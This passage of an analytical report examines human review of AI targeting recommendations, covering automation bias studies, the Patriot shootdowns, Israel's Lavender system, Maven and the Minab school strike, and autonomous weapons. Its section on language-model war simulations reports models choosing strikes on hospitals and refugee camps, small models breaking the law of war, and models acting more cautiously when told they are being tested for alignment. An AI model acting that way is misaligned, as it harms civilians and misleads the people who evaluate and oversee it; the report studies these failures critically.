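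This is a strong reason not to let a machine's own score determine when a person reviews its recommendations. A force could require review of every proposed strike on a person, whatever the score. For military objects, it could at least have people check a random sample of the high-confidence recommendations.

### Measuring the reviewer's share

A force that already has reviewers may want to know how much they influence what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure for this and applied it to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. Call the machine's classification Y, the person's choice to attack or not X, and the outcome Z. The person has the last word in this example, so Z depends only on X. The person's responsibility is

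Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the person's choice once the machine's classification is known.

If the person always agrees with the machine, its classification is enough to predict the person's decision with certainty, so the score is zero. Someone who ignores the machine completely scores 1, or 100 percent. If the machine classifies half the objects as targets, and the person overrules one in ten of those classifications and one in ten of the others, H(X) is 1, H(X|Y) is 0.47 and the score is 47 percent.

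"Responsibility" here means influence on the outcome, not blame, and the score doesn't show whether that influence was good. Someone who overruled one classification in ten at random would also score 47 percent, and someone who decided by coin toss would score 100. A careful reviewer who checked everything and found the machine right every time would score zero. A reviewer who overrules one classification in a hundred scores only about 8 percent, even if that one refusal prevents an attack on a school. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate a review process, but not proof that the reviewers are negligent.

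Douer and Meyer also calculated how much influence a perfectly rational person would have, meaning someone who knows how good the machine is and weighs its output accordingly. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the person's share of the influence falls below 20 percent, and at three times as good it is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the person's share is 40 to 60 percent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, since the person has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

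They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". In their model, a person who must approve attacks and a person who can only stop them have the same influence, because both people have the same information. But the model leaves out time, and a supervisor who needs 40 seconds to stop an attack can't do so if there are only 30. It also assumes the person and the machine have separate evidence. A reviewer who looks at the same video as the software will tend to share its mistakes, much as the crews in Uruzgan and Kabul kept seeing what they expected.

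### Ignoring a machine that is right

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment testing whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed a machine's recommendation. Students won a point for a right answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

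Half the students had an easy version of the task, in which an ideal observer would be right about 87 percent of the time without help. The others had a hard version, with a limit of about 69 percent. Each student worked with two machines of the same two accuracies. Their share of the decisions was:

| | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task, poor machine | 69% | 77% |
| Hard task, accurate machine | 12% | 46% |
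| Easy task, poor machine | 87% | 85% |
| Easy task, accurate machine | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row. Students who could barely judge the rectangles overrated themselves and overruled an accurate machine too often. They were worse at telling good items from bad than the machine alone, and would have done better by copying the light. They contributed more than they should have by the responsibility measure, and the extra contribution was mostly mistakes.

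A second experiment with 30 students found nearly the same gap. It also tested a machine set to miss almost no defects, which meant it flagged 65 percent of the good items too. The machine was right only about half the time when it showed a red light and 99 percent of the time when it showed a green one, but the students gave the green light far too little weight. Software set to catch every possible enemy would have the same pattern, so it would be most reliable when it indicated that someone is not a target.

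Students judging rectangles are in a very different position from officers judging people. The students also learned immediately whether each answer was right. Because officers often never learn this, they may find it even harder to judge how much to trust a machine.

### Automation bias

Most worry about human review concerns the opposite mistake, automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine, sometimes even against other evidence. Following a machine that is usually right is not in itself a bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. One of its examples is the British Post Office, where managers trusted the figures from accounting software despite strong evidence that it was faulty, which led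 to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

According to *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, people may also feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine, as they can when they share it with colleagues. Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that uncritical deference to machines increases under the pressure and stress typical of war.

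*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then saw advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI system that had either been extensively tested or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was correct.

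People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. If the advice contradicted them in about half the cases, as the design implies, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background knowledge of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI.

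The numbers don't fully support that interpretation, because they combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, so deferring to a well-tested adviser was often sensible. The 16 percent might reflect good judgment or stubbornness. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

Experiments that separate good advice from bad give clearer evidence of bias. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers on a simulated drone mission judge from briefly shown images whether targets were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

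Experts also follow wrong advice from machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's help. Those who received error-free advice scored 85 percent, and those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 percent.

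A more recent experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), measured how responsible such reviewers feel. Participants watched ten short videos of drone flights. When a flight became critical, a sound signalled that they should take over. Ten seconds later they saw six possible actions, some of which were unavailable in certain conditions, and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. On the last flight every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their moral responsibility. An officer who picks from a list that software has already shortened is in a similar position. But the ratings measure how responsible people feel, and someone can feel fully responsible for a crash that no choice would have prevented.

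### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews carried out 11 engagements. Nine stopped ballistic missiles, and two destroyed allied aircraft. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18.

The Patriot had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The engineering psychologist John Hawley led an Army study of how this could happen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft. Its developers had not fully fixed the problem, and crew training never included the warnings. The crews practised routines instead of difficult judgments. Their organisation's culture favoured "trusting the system without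 question", and the general who requested the study spoke of an "absolute trust in automation".

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders added a human check after the Tornado was lost. They put the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers "to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, destroying the F/A-18.

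The Tornado case fits automation bias well. In the F/A-18 case, the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do, so a general warning against trusting machines would not have helped. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and attributes both losses mainly to earlier decisions about design, training and command.

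Eleven engagements are too few to establish an error rate. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success", SpaceNews reported. Hawley's criticism is compatible with this, because a system can be very good at stopping missiles and still be dangerous to aircraft. The board also recommended giving operators more control over each engagement.

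More human control would not have prevented a worse mistake in 1988. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's bias towards the machine with the US Navy's bias towards the human when using Aegis, its shipboard combat system. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors who expected an attack reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain believed them.

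### What helps reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers judge more independently if they form an opinion before seeing the machine's output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People also liked them least, so busy officers might well look for ways around them.

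But Holbrook's volunteers also judged first, and most still switched to the robot's answer when it differed from theirs. Judging first probably isn't enough protection. Software could also record the first judgment, for example, and a second reviewer who hasn't seen either answer could judge the case when the two differ.

**Showing the evidence.** Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) describes their five studies with 731 people, mostly involving mazes.

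So it should help to show a reviewer the informant's original report, its date and the names of others who use the phone. A paragraph on why the man matches the profile of a bomb-maker may only make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Neither study used military intelligence, where the original evidence may be wrong.

Some reviews of proposed targets in Gaza reportedly lasted about 20 seconds. More time helps if the reviewer can use it to find mistakes. In the invented example, suppose extra time lets the reviewer stop 80 percent of the wrong strikes instead of 20 percent, without stopping more of the right ones. The extra time then adds 5.4 when the software is right 70 percent of the time, but only 0.9 when it is right 95 percent of the time. It adds nothing if the reviewer has no more evidence to check.

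Time pressure can also change which kind of AI help works best. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes logic-puzzle experiments in which participants used several forms of AI help differently under time pressure. The first experiment had 159 participants. A screen design that works well in a quiet office therefore needs another test at the speed of real operations.

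**Training.** General teaching about AI doesn't seem to be enough, since the doctors in Qazi's trial had all completed 20 hours of it. Practice with a particular system's failures looks more promising. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated plant, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some participants see the automated adviser fail during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always completely. This supports another Defense Science Board recommendation, that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios that include surprises.

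None of these experiments tested officers reviewing real strikes, so a force would have to measure its own reviewers. It could run exercises at the pace and with the screens they would have in war, mix recommendations it knows to be wrong with correct ones, and count how many of each the reviewers approve. This would give it estimates of a and b in the formula at the start of this section. If reviewers approve wrong recommendations as often as correct ones, the recommendations they approve are no more likely to be correct than unreviewed ones, and the review only adds delay.

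## AI-proposed targets in Gaza, Iraq and Iran

Israel has used software that helps propose targets in Gaza, and the United States has used such software in Iraq and Iran. People then approve the targets. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officers and officials, and the armed forces dispute some of it.

### How software proposes a target

A system that proposes targets starts by combining records. One person may appear as a phone number in one database, a face at a checkpoint in another and a tenant in a third. Software that links these entries saves an analyst hours of searching. But a wrong link puts someone else's history in that person's file, where everyone who opens it later will see it.

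The software may then score people or places by how closely they resemble known targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Israeli system Lavender scores people using patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address. War can make such clues useless. Suppose that in peacetime 60 percent of fighters and 5 percent of other people move often. Frequent moves then multiply the odds that someone is a fighter by 12. If fighting drives 80 percent of both groups from their homes, moving no longer helps identify fighters, but software that still uses the peacetime figures will keep multiplying the odds by 12. The war in Gaza displaced most of the population, and Israel has not published whether or how it adjusted Lavender for this.

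Next, the software ranks the candidates and passes those above some cutoff to people for approval. A lower cutoff produces more names, and usually a larger share of them are wrong. If 90 percent of the top 10,000 names are correct but only 60 percent of the next 10,000 are, then 75 percent of the combined list is correct. Some systems also suggest a weapon for each target.

### How more proposals shorten each check

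Software mostly saves time on preparing targets, and commanders decide how to use that time. Take a team with 80 working hours a day between them, who spend 50 minutes preparing each target and 10 minutes checking it. Software then cuts the preparation to two minutes. Suppose that one proposal in twenty is wrong, and that a 58-minute check catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, a 10-minute check 70 percent and a one-minute check 10 percent. With these invented figures, the team's options are:

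| | Targets a day | Check per target | Wrong targets attacked a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 80 | 10 minutes | 1.2 |
| Same number of targets, longer checks | 80 | 58 minutes | 0.4 |
| Same check, more targets | 400 | 10 minutes | 6 |
| Shorter check, many more targets | 1,600 | 1 minute | 72 |

The same software can cut mistaken strikes by two-thirds or multiply them by sixty. In the last row, they rise sixtyfold because there are twenty times as many targets and each strike is three times as likely to be a mistake.

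According to TechYes, an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven, the main American system, had helped US forces go from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and up to 5,000 with language models. If reviewers had an hour for each of 100 targets, the same reviewers would have six minutes for each of 1,000 and 72 seconds for each of 5,000. Some targets need much less than an hour. A warship at sea is easier to check than a building in a town, so a force could reserve most of its reviewers' time for places where civilians are likely to be.

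### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy

The main source on the Israeli systems is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

According to these officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including junior ones. In the first weeks of the war, the army relied on it almost completely. Officers did not have to examine why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and called people in his position a "rubber stamp". The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

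At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, it would take more than 18 years. But the 20-second check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman listed as a militant, because militants in Gaza are nearly all men. If ten names in a hundred are wrong and two of those ten belong to women, removing the women raises the share of correct names from 90 to about 92 percent and leaves eight wrongly listed men.

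The 10 percent figure came from the army's own test. Ynetnews reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results, concluded that 90 percent were right and approved the system for wide use. The sample reportedly contained several hundred names. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so sampling error is not the main problem. The staff probably judged the names against much the same intelligence the software had used, so they would have missed any errors in it. The result also applied only to the cutoff and the definition of a militant in use at the time, and one of Abraham's sources said that the number of names changed with the threshold the army set. If 90 percent was right and held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly listed. Nobody has published how many of those the army attacked.

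According to The Conversation's summary of the claims, a system called Where's Daddy? tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, in International Business Times UK, quotes one officer who told Abraham that the army bombed homes "as a first option" because it was easier. Another described attacks on houses that the target had already left, killing his family but not him. In targeting-cycle terms, the army had fixed the man's position but stopped tracking him. Abraham's sources also said that early in the war the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

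Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. It is less disputed because Israeli officials have promoted it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military's targeting software had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously. In November 2023 the military's website said Gospel produces a recommendation for a human researcher, with the goal that the recommendation and the researcher's conclusion match completely. A complete match could mean either that the software is excellent or that the researcher has stopped checking its recommendations.

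The Israeli military replied to the claims about Lavender in a statement to The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (AI Incident Database, 2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually rather than applying blanket allowances. The military denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one.

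The two accounts contradict each other on the last point, since a system that scores people by their resemblance to known militants is making such a prediction. Both accounts of the checks could be true, because the directives may have required an independent examination while officers under pressure to find more targets spent 20 seconds on it. The military's statement describes its rules but gives no figures for how long reviews took or how many names reviewers rejected, which would be the best answer to Abraham's sources.

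RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests Israel used them more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The individual figures are less certain than the general picture. Abraham's six sources were officers who had first-hand knowledge and described their own conduct unflatteringly, but six accounts can't establish how long a typical review took across the army.

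### Maven and the 2024 strikes in Iraq

The US military has been working on Project Maven since 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) calls it arguably the military's most significant AI project. The project began with software for recognising objects in drone video. The data company Palantir now supplies a much broader product, the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff choose targets, match them with weapons and send them for approval.

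The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy measure how well it recognizes objects. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old, and newer versions may do better. The figures also don't separate missed tanks from tractors mistaken for tanks, although only the second error puts a farmer in danger. Even recognizing a building perfectly would not establish who uses it.

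On 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student, died in the strikes in western Iraq. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* presents him as a civilian victim of AI-assisted war. Weeks after the strikes, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets for them. She also said a person checked the result of every step that involved AI.

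Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The command either kept no record of where it had used AI or couldn't find one when asked, so the public evidence doesn't show that software proposed the target whose bombing killed al-Rawi. One log entry for each of the 85 targets would have been enough to settle whether it did. Without such records, nobody can work out whether strikes that began with a software proposal kill civilians more or less often than other strikes.

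### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The most detailed account, the Bloomberg investigation *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

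Counts of the dead differ. The table includes figures from Bloomberg and from a UN fact-finding mission, as reported by the Hindustan Times. It also includes figures from two outlets close to the Iranian government or its allies, Al-Ahed News (*Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*) and Mehr News Agency (*Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood*).

| Who gives the count | People killed | Children among them |
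|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| UN mission | More than 150 | No figure reported |
| Iranian reports in Al-Ahed | At least 155 | 120, aged 7 to 12 |
| Iran's president | No total | 168 |
| Mehr, November 2026 | 175 | "Many", aged 7 to 12 |

The president's figure is well above the other counts of children, and he may have been giving an earlier total for all the dead. The two Iranian accounts that count teachers both give 26.

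#### What outsiders can check

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The building also appeared online as a school. Anyone who had looked for recent evidence about it could probably have learned what it was.

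American officials have spoken openly about using AI in the campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that AI helped staff process large amounts of information quickly and that people made the final decisions on what to strike, according to The New Indian Express.

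#### What anonymous officials said

Nearly everything known about events inside the command comes from anonymous officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

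The New York Times had earlier found that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because seven-year-old images would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. The military's images may have been older than reported or less clear, or staff who expected a naval facility may not have recognised a playground.

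The officials also said that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists had previously taken hours but now took several minutes. The site then went through further human reviews, and confidence that it was military stayed high. If each reviewer started from the same database entry, the reviews did not independently test whether that entry was correct.

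By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the site. This review was not required, but the officials said it had become routine in recent years.

Looking at a current image of every target would not have taken long. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or roughly two eight-hour days for ten people and 21 for one person. Officials said it was unclear whether a civilian-protection review would have raised doubts about the school. Such a review would have helped only if it included newer evidence, because a reviewer would have learned nothing from looking at the old image again.

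#### Whether people or software were at fault

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information and contradictions, the officials told Bloomberg, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. According to one person, the company added a function after the strike to look for reasons to disqualify a target, and the function has already found some anomalies.

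Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said the compound would have been a planned target from a list that the United States had built up over decades. They said AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and that people would have reviewed this one in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anyone had identified it as a school, it would have come off the list.

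The former leaders are probably right that the error began in a human-made record. It stayed there for about nine years, most of them without any rush to choose targets, so a slower process without Maven might have made the same mistake. But this doesn't show whether the command used its software safely. Ranking helped put the site among the first day's targets, and staff who believed that a machine was checking for old data had less reason to check for it themselves. The company said that this check wasn't its job, and nobody seems to have made sure that anyone else was responsible for it. Nothing in the public evidence suggests that AI alone decided on the attack.

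#### Official findings

Only the UN mission has published official findings. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that both this strike and another that day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes. The mission's report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

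The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame, then said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By September, officials said the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold it at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early December. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to hand it over. Until the Pentagon does, outsiders can't check the anonymous accounts of the 2019 note, the staff cuts and the reliance on Maven against the documents.

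### Tests of language models in simulated wars

Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, according to reports cited by The Decoder. The armed forces have published no test of Claude's use in Maven, but academic researchers have tested commercial language models in invented or historical conflicts.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, targets with both military and civilian uses (such as bridges), and civilian targets (including a hospital and a refugee camp).

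| Model | Games with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Civilian strikes per game that had any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | About 4.5 |
| Google's Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 5.4 |

The last column, which follows from the other two, suggests that the models differed mainly in how often they started attacking civilians. Once one of the six countries had done so, there were about five such strikes on average, whichever model was playing. The countries saw summaries of each other's moves, so one attack may have prompted others. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or mixed-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

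Deliberately bombing a hospital is illegal however rarely it happens, so these results are bad. They are also far from what random choices would produce. Six countries making three choices in each of 14 turns make 252 choices per game, and choosing at random from the list would produce an average of 42 civilian strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on the list were strikes. The study did not compare the models with human players, and all three are now well behind the best available models.

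*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law of war, but small models of the kind that could run on a drone or a soldier's device broke it in nearly 70 percent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to fit weaker hardware or removed information from the scenarios. Asking a model to reason step by step made violations less common. The scenarios deliberately contained legal traps, so 70 percent is not an estimate of how often a small model would break the law in ordinary use. Still, given the gap between large and small models, a force that fields a small model cannot rely on test results from a large one.

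A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios combined low and high values of five factors: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with a sentence added at the start saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

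The extra sentence cut average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, and willingness fell in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.83 to almost zero. The chance of success mattered most in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths mattered most in 12 with it. Most of this change came from lower weights on success and public support rather than greater concern for civilians. On average, the relative weight on civilian deaths did not clearly change.

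Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceptive, and the experiment can't show why they changed their answers. It tested only one unusually blunt sentence, without another added sentence for comparison. The decision it tested was also about starting a war, which differs from choosing a target. Still, a force that tests a model in an obvious exam may see more cautious behaviour than it will get in operations. It is safer to make test cases look like the model's daily work and mix them in with it.

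None of these tests covers the kind of mistake made at Minab. In Drinkall's test, the list of actions labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the test measured whether the models would choose to attack it. A model that would never choose to bomb a school can still recommend bombing one if the database lists it as a naval facility. To test for that, researchers would have to give the model outdated or conflicting records and see whether it detects the problem. Li and colleagues came closer by adding conflicting intelligence reports to some scenarios, but their models were choosing tactics, not checking a list of 1,000 buildings. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender as scoring people from patterns in their data, so tests of chatbots also reveal little about its errors.

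## Weapons that select their target without an operator

In Gaza and Iran, people approved each strike, sometimes in seconds. With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves the particular object it attacks. Instead, people decide before launch what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. If they then lose contact with it, they can't change these limits.

### What people decide before launch

A target profile describes the kind of thing a weapon may attack, in terms its sensors can measure. Outlook India (2026), which summarises the Red Cross's account, gives heat, movement, shape and speed as examples. The profile can also be a type of radio signal. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (International Business Times) reports that the profile for a drone with a camera is often a category, such as "military truck" or "person", that software has learned from thousands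 of images.

The software scores how closely an object matches the profile, and the weapon attacks if the score passes a cutoff. Otherwise it can keep looking until it reaches a limit on time or area, and then abandon the attack. The commander had the same options for the man in the yard, as well as capture. But the commander could weigh them with the man in view. The people who launch an autonomous weapon have to choose a rule in advance that covers every object it might meet.

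With a lower cutoff, the weapon finds more enemy vehicles but also hits more of other people's vehicles. A longer search makes both more likely. Someone must also decide what the weapon does if it loses contact with its operators. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive listed degraded communications among the failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

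Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises Ukraine's president, describes a simple targeting rule in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). The drone is told to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees that looks like the one it has been shown. It stops searching once it finds a match. The rule makes no exception for a warehouse where families are sheltering, unless someone planned for that beforehand and the camera can tell the difference.

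### How a 95 percent accurate detector is wrong half the time

Suppose the software recognises 95 percent of real targets and correctly rejects 95 percent of everything else. If 100 of 2,000 objects are real targets, the software flags 95 of them, along with 5 percent of the other 1,900 objects, which is also 95. Half of its alarms are false, so an autonomous weapon that attacks at every alarm attacks the wrong object half the time.

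A stricter cutoff or a different place can change this a great deal. Say the stricter cutoff finds only 70 percent of the targets but flags just 0.5 percent of other objects, and that in a place with few civilians half the objects are targets. For every 100 real targets present, the results are:

| Place and cutoff | Targets attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
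| Among civilians, ordinary cutoff | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| Among civilians, strict cutoff | 70 | 9.5 | 12% |
| Few civilians, ordinary cutoff | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Few civilians, strict cutoff | 70 | 0.5 | 0.7% |

Among civilians, a weapon with the strict cutoff misses 25 more targets but makes about 85 fewer mistaken attacks. Moving the weapon to the emptier place prevents slightly more mistaken attacks and causes no extra misses, but the enemy may not be there.

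The table assumes that targets are present. If the enemy has left, every attack is a mistake, and a weapon that keeps searching will probably make one eventually. With the ordinary cutoff, a weapon that passes 20 harmless objects has a 64 percent chance of attacking at least one of them. With the strict cutoff, the chance is about 10 percent, but it rises to 39 percent after 100 objects, so even a weapon with good software needs a limit on how long it searches.

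Looking at the same object several times helps if the first image was blurred, but not much if a tractor resembles a rocket launcher from every angle.

The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to have performed appropriately "under realistic conditions". A realistic test should match the proportion of real targets the weapon would encounter, so testing a weapon for use in farming country requires far more tractors than tanks.

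### Ships' guns and the Harpy

Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that defends ships, since 1980. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself. Its target profile is roughly any object that approaches the ship very fast, which few civilian objects do. It has a short range, and the crew can switch it off.

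The Phalanx shipboard gun has hit friendly forces by mistake. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. Leaving the gun on standby also carries risk. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby.

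The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the same era, flies over an area and dives at radars that are transmitting. No operator chooses which radar it attacks. It can search for hours, far from the people who launched it, so they know less about its surroundings than a ship's crew does about theirs. But air-defence radars, which civilians rarely operate, send out distinctive signals. The signal can't show who is beside the radar, or whether the enemy has put it on a hospital roof.

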